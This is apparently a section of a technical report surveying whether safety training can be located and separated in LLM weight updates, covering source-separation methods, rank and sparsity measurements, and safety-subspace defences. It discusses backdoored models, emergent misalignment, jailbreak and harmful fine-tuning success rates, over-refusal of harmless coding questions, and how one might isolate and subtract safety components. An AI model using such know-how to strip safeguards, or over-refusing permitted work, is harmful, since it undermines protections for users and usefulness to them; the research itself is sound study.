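Putting all the updates side by side in one wide matrix and taking its largest singular directions can fail to find the shared directions, even without noise, because a direction can be large without being shared. Yang and Ma give an example with two three-by-three matrices that share the direction $(1,0,0)$ and have perpendicular individual directions. When their parameter $\epsilon$ is 0.5, this method returns a direction 38 degrees away from the shared one.

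Angle-based JIVE (AJIVE), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem by using only the directions in each update and ignoring their sizes. It builds a projection onto the leading singular directions of each update, averages these projections, and keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. If there is no noise and the diversity condition holds, shared directions have an eigenvalue of 1 and all others have at most $1-\theta$, so the method recovers the shared directions exactly.

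With noise, the number of variants matters. Let $\eta=\sigma\sqrt n/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical noise in each entry, $n$ is the width of the matrices and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the noiseless updates. For square matrices of low rank, with parts of similar strength and moderate noise, Yang and Ma prove that, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;\eta\sqrt{\frac1N+\frac{r}{nN\theta}}\;+\;\frac{\eta^2}{\theta\min(1,N\theta)}$$

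Here $r$ is the number of shared directions, and the error is 0 for a perfect estimate. Quadrupling the number of variants halves the square-root term. Yang and Ma also show that no method can beat this rate when the noise is low. The other term stops falling once $N$ reaches $1/\theta$.

If $\theta=0.25$ and $\eta=0.1$, and we ignore the constants, the two terms are about 0.05 and 0.04 with 4 variants. With 100 variants, they are 0.01 and 0.04, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the second term, which more variants can't reduce. If $\eta$ is 0.01 instead, the square-root term remains larger until there are over 600 variants.

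The persistent error comes from the singular value decomposition of each noisy matrix, which systematically tilts the estimated directions. Averaging removes random errors but not this shared tilt. In simulations with 20 by 20 matrices, the error levelled off even as the number of matrices rose to 10,000. Yang and Ma then studied an estimator that uses the true shared directions to estimate the individual parts, and its error did not vanish either. This suggests that the obstacle is fundamental, but they did not prove that it affects every method.

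For a small, fixed number of variants, they found that no method can even tell whether two matrices share a direction if $\theta$ is far below $\eta$. The analysis also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent across entries. Rounding errors in published weights are not Gaussian, and random variation between training runs may affect many weights together, so the numbers above are only a rough guide to what an observer of real updates could expect.

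### Updates as mixtures of sources

JIVE assumes that some directions belong to everyone and others to one variant. But developers may train every variant on the same ingredients in different amounts. One variant might have had a lot of refusal data and a little code, and another the reverse. An alternative model treats each update as a mixture of $m$ sources:

$$M_i=\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_{ik}S_k$$

where $S_k$ is the effect of ingredient $k$ on the weights and $a_{ik}$ is the amount of it in variant $i$. If the amounts were known, this would be easy. From $M_1=S_1+S_2$ and $M_2=S_1+2S_2$, it follows that $S_2=M_2-M_1$ and $S_1=2M_1-M_2$. Blind source separation is the problem of finding the sources when nobody knows the amounts. The usual illustration is a room with several people talking and several microphones, each of which records a different mixture of the voices.

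Independent component analysis (ICA) solves the problem by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. For weights, this means knowing how much one source changed a particular weight doesn't help predict how much another source changed it. Each position in the matrix is one observation of the mixture, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix provides 16.8 million observations.

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this assumption is enough if two other conditions hold. The first is that at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The second is that the table of amounts $a_{ik}$ has full column rank, which means there are at least as many variants as sources and no source's amounts are a linear combination of the others'. If every variant had twice as much code as refusal data, for example, nobody could separate the two. When the conditions hold, the distribution of the mixtures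 determines the sources up to their order and scale. The unknown scale is harmless because doubling $S_k$ halves every $a_{ik}$ and leaves the contribution $a_{ik}S_k$ the same. The unknown order matters more because the calculation does not indicate which source is the refusal data.

Gaussian sources are excluded because rotating them can leave their joint distribution unchanged. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance, plotted against each other, form a round cloud of points. Any rotation gives another round cloud whose coordinates are still independent and Gaussian, so the data cannot show which rotation is right. Suppose instead that each source is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so that the points form the corners of a square. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is $\sqrt2$, 0 or $-\sqrt2$, and one is zero exactly when the other is not. This dependence shows that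 the rotation is wrong. A single Gaussian source causes no trouble, because it can only mix with a non-Gaussian one, and this mixing creates a detectable dependence.

Some weight updates probably pass the Gaussian test. Reinforcement learning leaves most weights almost unchanged and moves others much further, so the distribution of its updates has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, unlike a Gaussian. Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to judge. Each weight's change is the sum of many small steps, and such sums tend towards a bell curve, but the steps are correlated and some parts of a matrix move more than others.

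Independence is more doubtful, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that separate training runs changed the same weights more often than chance would predict, even with different data. If refusal training and code training both mainly move the small weights, then where one makes a large change, the other is more likely to make a change too, and ICA could return blends of the two. The linear model is also questionable. Comon's theorem applies only to sources that add up in fixed proportions, but twice as much refusal data may not move the weights twice as far, and an ingredient's effect can depend on what else is in the mixture.

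### The labelling problem

Even a perfect separation returns unlabeled components. *Supervised Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Multi-Trial Source Separation* (2025) says this limits how interpretable ICA can be without supervision, and proposes adding information about the trials in which scientists recorded the data. For model weights, the corresponding information is what each variant was trained on.

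Suppose an observer has variants A and B below, and a perfect method for finding what they share.

| Variant | Chat format | Polite tone | Refusals | Own subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | code |
| B | yes | yes | yes | medicine |
| C | yes | yes | no | law |

The part that A and B share contains the chat format, the polite tone and the refusals. The diversity condition holds because code and medicine are different, but it doesn't separate these three components. It would be a mistake to call the whole shared part the safety update, and subtracting it could damage the model's ability to hold a conversation. Even a hundred more variants like A and B would not isolate the refusals. Adding variant C makes this possible because C's training is known to have left refusals out, so the part all three variants share includes the format and tone but not the refusals.

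Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, used this kind of contrast to make a model less toxic. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text, then compared the resulting update with those of seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics and on Roman history. They counted directions as shared if the angle between them was less than about 23 degrees (a squared cosine above 0.85). They removed the shared directions from the toxic update and subtracted the rest of the update from the base model.

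The score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell from 79.1 to 32.1, while average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 34.2. Subtracting the whole toxic update lowered the toxicity score only to 73.1 and reduced accuracy more, to 31.5. Accuracy also fell less as the number of unrelated models grew. This makes sense if much of the toxic update consisted of changes that fine-tuning on almost any text would produce.

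A higher threshold misclassified shared directions as individual ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as more of the component was subtracted. A lower threshold left some of the toxicity in place. Damirchi and colleagues could call their component toxic because they had chosen toxic training text, but it may also include other features of that text, such as sentence length.

Building the separation into training does not solve the problem either. *JIVEAdapter* (Abdali and Cameron, 2026) fine-tunes a small language model on several tasks with an update of the form $J+I_t$, where $J$ is the same for all tasks and $I_t$ is specific to each. The method keeps the output directions of each $I_t$ at right angles to those of $J$. This did not reduce accuracy, which averaged 89.1 over eight language tasks, compared with 88.8 and 88.4 for two other multi-task methods. A developer who trained this way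 would know exactly which numbers were shared. But $J$ collects whatever helps all the tasks, so if the training data for every task included refusals and the same chat format, both could end up in $J$.

A program can learn to attach names if it has labelled examples. *The Reference Matters* (2026) does this by predicting attributes of a model from the difference between its weights and a reference. The labels must still come from outside the weights, and the program cannot distinguish attributes that always occur together in the examples.

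### Training with and without safety data

The most direct source of a label is a pair of training runs, one with the safety examples and one without, that share their starting weights, settings and random seed. The difference between the two results,

$$W_{\text{with}}-W_{\text{without}}$$

is due to the safety data by construction, whatever its rank or sparsity. No assumption about the structure of the update is necessary.

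The meaning of the difference depends on what replaces the safety examples. If nothing replaces them, the run without them trains on fewer conversations, so the difference includes some practice in the chat format. If harmless requests with helpful answers replace them, the effect of the format cancels out and the difference reflects refusals more specifically. Replacing each refusal with one in a different tone would isolate the effect of tone.

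Two runs can also drift apart by chance, for reasons unrelated to safety, because changing a few examples early in training alters every later step. Suppose safety data raises a weight by 0.10 on average, but each run also varies randomly by about 0.05. The difference within one pair of runs then has a typical error of 0.07, more than two-thirds the size of the effect. Averaging over 16 pairs reduces the error to 0.018.

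The effect can also depend on the rest of the training. Four runs are enough to measure this, as in the following made-up example for a single weight:

| | Without safety data | With safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Without coding data | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| With coding data | 1.50 | 1.60 |

Safety data adds 0.20 on its own but only 0.10 alongside the coding data. Both figures are correct, but 0.10 is the relevant one for measuring what safety training contributed to a released model, because that model was also trained on the coding data.

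Comparing a pair of variants can show what caused a behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when they used the same code but presented it as teaching material, so the harmful behaviour must have come from the apparent intent behind the code. Decomposing the harmful model's weights alone could not have established this. The experiment compared behaviour, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's would give the corresponding difference in the update.

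Outsiders rarely have the training data for such experiments, so they must fall back on assumptions about what safety training looks like.

### Finding an unwanted trait from one update

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, offer one set of assumptions that needs only a single update. Their aim is to let a model learn a task without also picking up a trait that happens to accompany it in the training data, such as the malicious intent behind the insecure code. They write the gradient from each training example, which is the change to the weights that the example calls for, as the sum of a trait part and a task part. They then assume the following:

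- **The trait is coherent.** Every example pushes the weights in the same rank-one direction $u_Sv_S^{\top}$, by a positive amount that averages $\bar\alpha$.
- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, because writing insecure code, for instance, involves many kinds of flaw. The rest of the task part varies randomly between examples, with a typical size of at most $\tau$.
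- **The trait is surprising.** The pretrained model does not expect it to accompany the task, so $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than both $\|\mu_T\|_F$ and $\tau/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the number of examples.

If the update $\Delta$ is proportional to the sum of these gradients, its largest singular directions $u_1$ and $v_1$ approximate those of the trait. Let $q$ be the cosine of the angle between $u_1$ and $u_S$ times the cosine of the angle between $v_1$ and $v_S$, ignoring signs, so that a perfect match gives $q=1$. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

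$$1-q\;\le\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{r_T}}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_T\|_F}{\bar\alpha}+O\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt n}\right)$$

If the task's average gradient is a fifth as large as the trait's and spreads over 16 directions, $q$ is at least 0.9, ignoring the last term, which goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

The method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model once with LoRA to find $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each matrix. It then restarts from the original weights and removes the component along $u_1v_1^{\top}$ from every gradient. It does not delete anything the pretrained model already stored in that direction.

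In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers to 4.0% of unrelated questions, excluding incoherent answers. GRASP reduced this to zero, while the share of code completions with flaws, which the model was trained to produce, fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. In the third test, which used politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

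These results support the idea that a coherent trait can dominate an update. They don't solve the labelling problem, because assuming that the trait is surprising amounts to assuming that the largest direction is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that the theorem gives no guarantee when this is false, which they consider a strength. But the program still finds a largest direction and removes it, even if that direction is part of the task. The researchers suggest that someone who knows the subject inspect the direction before it is removed.

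A developer's full post-training update may not fit these assumptions. Refusals could well be a coherent trait in this sense, but so could the chat format, which appears in every example. If refusals are only a small share of the data, the chat format is more likely to produce the largest direction.

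## The measured rank and sparsity of real safety updates

Methods for separating updates require that the updates have low rank, change few weights or differ from one another in direction. Measurements on public models show that these assumptions often fail. Full fine-tuning on refusals produces high-rank updates, and rounding accounts for much of the sparsity of reinforcement learning updates. Most measurements concern training for mathematics, coding or general helpfulness, so they are only indirect evidence about safety training.

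### Ways to measure rank

Rounding error alone can push the exact rank of an update to the maximum, which makes it a poor guide. Stable rank is less sensitive to tiny singular values. It divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest one squared:

$$\text{srank}(M)=\frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|^2}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\sigma_3^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Stable rank lies between 1 and the exact rank. Another measure, effective rank, is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If a matrix has $k$ equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero, both measures give $k$. The three-by-three update at the start of this report has nonzero singular values of 0.03 and 0.01. Its exact rank is 2, its stable rank is $0.0010/0.0009=1.11$ and its effective rank is 1.75.

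A high stable rank rules out a good low-rank approximation. Each of the $k$ largest singular values has a square of at most $\sigma_1^2$, so together they account for at most a fraction $k/\text{srank}(M)$ of the sum of squares. But a moderate stable rank does not guarantee a good approximation. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of $4195/100$, or about 42, but its best rank-42 approximation captures only 3.4% of the sum of squares.

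The rank sufficient for a behaviour is the lowest LoRA rank at which training produces the behaviour about as well as higher ranks do. It depends on the task, the data and the starting model, and it can be far below the rank of the update that full fine-tuning produces.

### Refusal training in reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the rank and sparsity of a safety update by fully fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then subtracting the original weights. The stable rank of the difference was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. In those layers, the largest direction therefore accounted for only 1% to 2.5% of the sum of squared entries, and a rank-16 approximation could account for at most 16% to 40%.

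They then trained the same model with LoRA at rank 1, changing only the feed-forward matrices, and did the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored safety by asking each model 310 questions that violate typical usage policies and having a second model judge the answers. They tested reasoning with mathematics, science and coding questions.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
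| 7B, safety | High | About 0.03 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| 7B, reasoning | Below the original model | Best checkpoints above the original model on every test |
| 14B, safety | High | About the same |
| 14B, reasoning | Below the original model | Slightly below the original model |

Some of the loss from full fine-tuning was probably over-refusal, because the fully fine-tuned models often declined to answer harmless coding questions.

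Reasoning scores generally fell as the LoRA rank rose, and safety scores fell between rank 4 and rank 64. The fully fine-tuned model was safer than the rank-64 model, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to train. Rank-one updates to a single matrix in each of 16 middle layers balanced safety against mathematics and science about as well as updating that matrix in every layer.

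In a simplified linear model, if the change that a task requires has stable rank $s$, LoRA at rank $r$ provably leaves a loss of at least $C(1-r/s)$, where $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. At $r=1$ and $s=50$, the loss is at least 98% of $C$, so LoRA would learn almost nothing. Since rank 1 worked in practice, the refusal task probably did not require most of the directions that full fine-tuning changed.

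The result may not extend to every kind of safety training. Every refusal in the dataset began with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a policy with many exceptions might need more directions. LoRA also failed to balance safety and usefulness well in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think this happened because instruction following is a simpler skill than reasoning and so is easier to disturb, but the model was also much smaller than the others.

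### Why a high-rank update can act like a simple one

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found a similar gap in 18 language models. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 changed the average accuracy by only 0.003. They also trained updates with no rank limit to teach the models behaviours such as answering in a certain language or persona, or copying their input. These updates had a median stable rank of 47, but the models learned the behaviours only about as well as with LoRA.

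Rank describes what a matrix does to every possible input, whereas behaviour depends on the inputs that actually occur. Let $z$ be the vector that a weight matrix receives, and let $\mu$ be its average over many prompts. The update adds

$$\Delta z=\Delta\mu+\Delta(z-\mu)$$

The first term, which is the same for every prompt, accounted for 95% of the squared size of what the unrestricted updates added, compared with 90% for LoRA. Even a full-rank update can add nearly the same vector for different inputs. For example, if $\Delta$ is a two-by-two matrix with 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its rank and stable rank are both 2. For the inputs $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, $\Delta$ adds $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, and about 99% of the squared size comes from the constant vector $(1,0)$.

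Gröger and colleagues then trained a single constant vector for each layer and kept all the weights frozen. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA at rank 8 and 0.620 for the original models. But the other part of an unrestricted update still matters, since the constant part alone kept only 69% of the improvement for traits such as language and persona.

They did not test refusals, but the same explanation could apply. A constant push can make a model refuse only harmful requests if the model already represents harmful and harmless requests differently, because later layers combine the push with that information. The behaviour would then be simple even though the update was not, but methods that recover a base model from low-rank variants need the update itself to have low rank.

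### LoRA is not a compressed version of full fine-tuning

LoRA does not seem to find the most important directions of the update that full fine-tuning would have made. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. After LoRA, some of the leading singular vectors resembled none of the pretrained ones. Fully fine-tuned models did not have these vectors, which the paper calls intruder dimensions.

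Four variations on LoRA also produced intruder dimensions, which grew as training continued. A Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics had no intruder dimensions when the LoRA rank was 2,048, half the width of the matrix. LoRA and full fine-tuning can therefore teach the same task while changing the matrix in different ways. Even if LoRA can teach refusals at rank 1, a developer's fully fine-tuned model might not contain a matching rank-one component to find and subtract.

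Finding intruder dimensions also requires the pretrained matrix, so they do not help an observer who has only the trained matrix.

### Reading behaviours from the largest directions

When the base model's weights are available, the largest directions of an update can be informative even if they account for little of its total size. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan found that the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to newly learned behaviours. They monitored how strongly the model's internal activity pointed along these vectors as it ran. In models with a backdoor, where a secret trigger switches off safety, this stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. In models trained to forget a topic, it detected questions about that topic with up to 95.42% accuracy.

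They also applied the method to instruction-tuned models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The directions pointed to specific emphases in the fine-tuning, including marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A leading direction of a commercial update can therefore be unrelated to refusals.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether the purpose of training can also be identified from the weights. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some with ordinary SFT and others with DPO on reversed preferences, which favoured either the more harmful answer or the less helpful one. Paul gave a simple classifier features of each adapter, including its stable rank, its effective rank and the angles between its leading directions and those of the ordinary adapters.

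The classifier separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones perfectly, but the test set for this comparison had only five adapters. Update size did not distinguish the two kinds, because both grew in the same way with longer training. All the DPO runs used the same random seed and just 200 examples, so adapters with the same purpose may have looked alike partly because they were trained on the same text.

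The features were also related to behaviour. The adapters that favoured harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the compliance rate.

However, the classifier failed on adapters that Paul had built from directions in the model's internal activity, without gradient descent. Models with these adapters could no longer write coherent text, yet the classifier rated them all healthier than every DPO adapter. Labels learned from one training method may therefore be wrong for another, and an observer often doesn't know which method a developer used.

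### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

The measured sparsity of an update depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if training moved it by no more than 0.00001. Preference training with DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models they examined.

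A fixed threshold misses changes to small weights. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* uses a threshold proportional to each weight's size, which detects any change in the stored value. With this test, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged.

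The choice of threshold greatly affects the measured sparsity of individual models. *Sparsity Curse* applies the fixed threshold to DeepScaleR, a small model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and reports 77.4% of weights as unchanged. The proportional threshold gives 53.8%, which doubles the estimated share of changed weights from 23% to 46%.

The training method is also not a reliable predictor of how many weights an update leaves unchanged. In *Sparsity Curse*, one model trained by SFT has 60% of its weights unchanged, while one trained by reinforcement learning has only 47%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the data mattered more than the method. SFT on answers the model had generated itself left about 90% of weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged.

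A model that normally complies is unlikely to produce refusals that someone else wrote, so initial safety training on them will probably change most of its weights. Later reinforcement learning may change fewer, because the model has already learned to refuse.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that sparse updates to four models were nearly full-rank, with average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. Even a small number of changes can produce full rank if they are scattered. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, about 20 randomly placed non-zero entries per row make full rank almost certain. An update that changed only 5% of the weights would have about 205 per row.

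They also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models matched the originals to within 0.0001 at every weight and performed at least as well overall. Training a small set of weights was therefore enough to reproduce the results of these runs, but identifying that set required completing a training run first.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that under 1% of a model's parameters can be enough to suppress harmful answers. The paper's method changes only the weights of selected "safety neurons", and it made models safer in languages with little safety data. These results don't show that ordinary safety training is equally sparse. An edit like this would be hard to separate from a low-rank update, because a change confined to a few columns is itself low-rank.

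### How much of the sparsity is rounding

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same from one step to the next. This contradicts the earlier view of Mukherjee and colleagues that most unchanged weights had received no training signal.

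Individual training steps are too small to change the rounded weights. Training typically keeps a more precise copy of the weights in the 32-bit format float32 and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. A typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003, but a weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. That takes about 26 steps in the same direction. Many weights move back and forth instead, so their rounded values never change.

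*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this by repeating its training in float32. The models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. The experiments in *The Path Not Taken* support the same conclusion, because most of the sparsity disappeared when a higher learning rate made the steps larger. Every training method tried in *RL's Razor* also produced full-rank updates.

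*The Path Not Taken* nevertheless argues that precision only amplifies an existing pattern. Rounding can hide small changes, but it does not explain why training consistently makes larger changes in some regions of a matrix than in others. The two explanations are compatible, because reinforcement learning makes small, uneven changes and rounding turns the smallest of them into exact zeros.

For someone comparing published files, the number format matters more than the cause of the sparsity. Taking base values from the entries where variants agree can work for bfloat16 files, but in float32 files from the same training runs, almost every entry would differ slightly between variants. Because the changes are small, an observer could still estimate the base closely but could not recover it exactly.

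### Where the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues found that two training runs still changed many of the same weights even when their random seeds, data and algorithms all differed. Of the weights that one run changed, 59.1% also changed in the other, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

*The Path Not Taken* compares five runs of reinforcement learning from the same starting model. In one layer's matrices, both runs in a pair changed 55% to 60% of the weights that either changed, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes form visible stripes along rows or columns. When the researchers rotated the internal coordinates of certain layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. This is strong evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights determines where the changes occur.

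Such stripes do not meet the conditions of the theorems about sparse changes, which require the changes to fall in random places or to be spread very thinly over rows and columns.

Updates can fall in the same places and still point in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the updates of two models trained separately by reinforcement learning on mathematics are nearly at right angles in every layer, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The following pair shows how this is possible:

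$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The non-zero entries are in the same positions, but the products of matching entries add up to $1-1=0$, so the cosine is zero. This result suggests that the two updates do not contain a large identical part, but it does not establish the diversity condition, which concerns column spaces. Here the columns of $M_1$ and the columns of $M_2$ each span the whole plane, so the two column spaces share every direction.

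Separate runs of refusal training may be more alike than separate runs of mathematics training, because refusals resemble one another more than solutions do. Measuring this would require doing several safety-only runs from the same base model and computing the largest eigenvalue of their averaged projections at a stated cutoff.

### Which guarantees apply

The last column of the table applies to an observer who has several variants but no base model. In every row, whatever this observer recovered would still contain any safety training that all the variants inherited. The percentages of unchanged weights are for bfloat16 files, and the DPO figures use the fixed threshold.

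| Training method | Low rank? | Sparse? | Diverse across runs? | What an observer can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Yes, up to the chosen rank | No | Not established for refusals | Three variants determine the common ancestor if their directions are jointly independent |
| Full SFT on refusals | No, stable rank about 40 to 100 | Probably not; most other SFT leaves under 20% unchanged | Not established | No guarantee |
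| DPO on data close to the model's own output | No, nearly full rank | Yes, 81% to 95% unchanged in Tülu 3 | Positions overlap more than chance | No theorem covers the measured pattern, but agreement between variants reveals many base values |
| DPO on unfamiliar data | Not established | No, about 7% unchanged | Not established | No guarantee |
| Reinforcement learning, bfloat16 files | No, nearly full rank | Often, 36% to 92% unchanged | Positions overlap, but updates on mathematics were nearly at right angles | As for DPO on familiar data, with more entries unresolved when more weights change |
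| Reinforcement learning, float32 files | No, full rank | No | Not established | No guarantee of exact recovery |

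## Whether safety has weight directions of its own

An observer who has a model's whole update still has to find the safety part of it. This would be easy if safety training used a set of directions in weight space that other training does not use. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that such a set, called a safety subspace, exists. Ponkshe and colleagues ran the most direct test and found none among the leading directions of updates to five models.

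### Two requirements

Ponkshe and colleagues set two criteria for a safety subspace. Weight updates that strengthen or weaken safety should lie mostly inside the subspace. Updates for unrelated tasks should lie mostly outside it, and projecting them onto it should leave the model's safety unchanged.

The energy ratio measures how much of an update lies inside. For a subspace of $k$ directions with projection $P_k$, it is

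$$E_k(\Delta)=\frac{\|P_k\Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}$$

A subspace of $k$ randomly chosen directions in a matrix of width $d$ holds about $k/d$ of an update, so 41 directions in a 4,096-wide matrix would hold about 1% by chance. If a subspace of that size held 60% of every safety update and 1% of every mathematics update, it would be a good candidate for a safety-specific subspace. If it also held 60% of every mathematics update, it would only contain the directions that training generally uses.

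### A few directions that carry refusals

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the first requirement in *LoX*. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on up to 65,600 pairs of answers, subtracted the original weights from the trained ones, and took the singular value decomposition of each matrix's update. They then added only the largest components back to the original weights. Six components per matrix were enough to make the model about as safe as the fully trained one, judged on 100 harmful requests. Three were enough for a Llama model trained on fewer pairs and for two Mistral models.

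These pieces are a small part of the update. In the Llama model, the ten largest directions accounted for about 39% of the update's norm, or roughly 15% of its energy.

LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens these directions to protect the model from later fine-tuning:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_0+\Delta+\alpha P_k\Delta$$

With $k=6$ and $\alpha=1.25$, the six directions become 2.25 times as strong as they were originally. Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five datasets with and without this step, then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests whose responses got the most unsafe rating.

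| Later fine-tuning | Attack success without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples teaching total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The last result is unstable, as it averages three LoX runs that came out at 12%, 38% and 77%. In a Llama model trained on only 22,500 pairs, LoX raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%.

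LoX does not establish the second requirement, because the same six directions may also affect other behaviour, and there are signs that they do. Before any further fine-tuning, extrapolation lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale and shortened some of its refusals to "No" or "None". At $\alpha=1.5$, the model began to produce nonsense.

Perin and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting these directions. After training on GSM8K, the top ten directions' share of the total update's norm fell from 0.39 to 0.22. But adding an unrelated, perpendicular change 1.5 times as large as the safety update would dilute the share to about 0.21 without changing the safety directions.

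### LoRA updates and the model's main directions

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) addressed the second requirement by asking why LoRA can add safety with little loss of general ability. They fine-tuned three instruction-following models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past refusals, each paired with a safe answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data cut the success rate to 0.05%, but the knowledge score fell to 9.3. They found that fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions. LoRA lowered the knowledge score of Mistral 7B more than that of Llama, from 56.8 to 53.4.

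Their explanation concerns the directions in which a matrix reads its input, the right singular vectors. They took the eight leading ones of the update, $V_\Delta$, and the eight leading ones of the matrix before safety training, $V_0$, and looked for the largest entry of

$$V_\Delta^{\top}V_0$$

Each entry is the cosine of the angle between one direction from each set. Even in the matrices with the highest values, the cosines were typically below 0.1 for LoRA updates and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the model's existing abilities.

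The LoRA figure is close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A model like Llama 3.1 8B has about 190 matrices that take inputs of this width, and with 64 comparisons each, that makes about 12,000. The largest of 12,000 random cosines would be about 0.06. LoRA also starts from a random matrix $A$, and every input direction of $BA$ lies in the row space of $A$. If training moved $A$ only a little, the overlap would be low regardless of what the adapter had learned.

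A comparison with other subjects partly answers this objection. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on finance and on code, again with 4,000 examples each. Both overlapped more with the model's main directions than the safety adapter did, and both damaged general performance more. The training content therefore makes some difference, although learning to refuse may require smaller changes to $A$ than learning code does.

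A larger problem is that an update perpendicular to the eight main directions can still overlap with other skills. Pretrained matrices use nearly all of their 4,096 input directions, including those with small singular values, and only a zero update is perpendicular to every direction of a full-rank matrix. A refusal adapter and a coding adapter could both be perpendicular to the eight main directions and still coincide exactly.

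Mou and colleagues also measured how far training shifted the model's internal activity. Compared with full fine-tuning on refusals, LoRA shifted it less for ordinary prompts and more for jailbreaks, although LoRA's weight changes were larger in most layers. This is better evidence that the adapter acts selectively on certain inputs, but it doesn't show whether the change has its own weight directions.

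### Defences that assume a safety direction

The defences SaLoRA and AsFT use nearly opposite rules. SaLoRA keeps fine-tuning out of the directions associated with safety, while AsFT tries to keep it along the direction in which alignment moved the weights.

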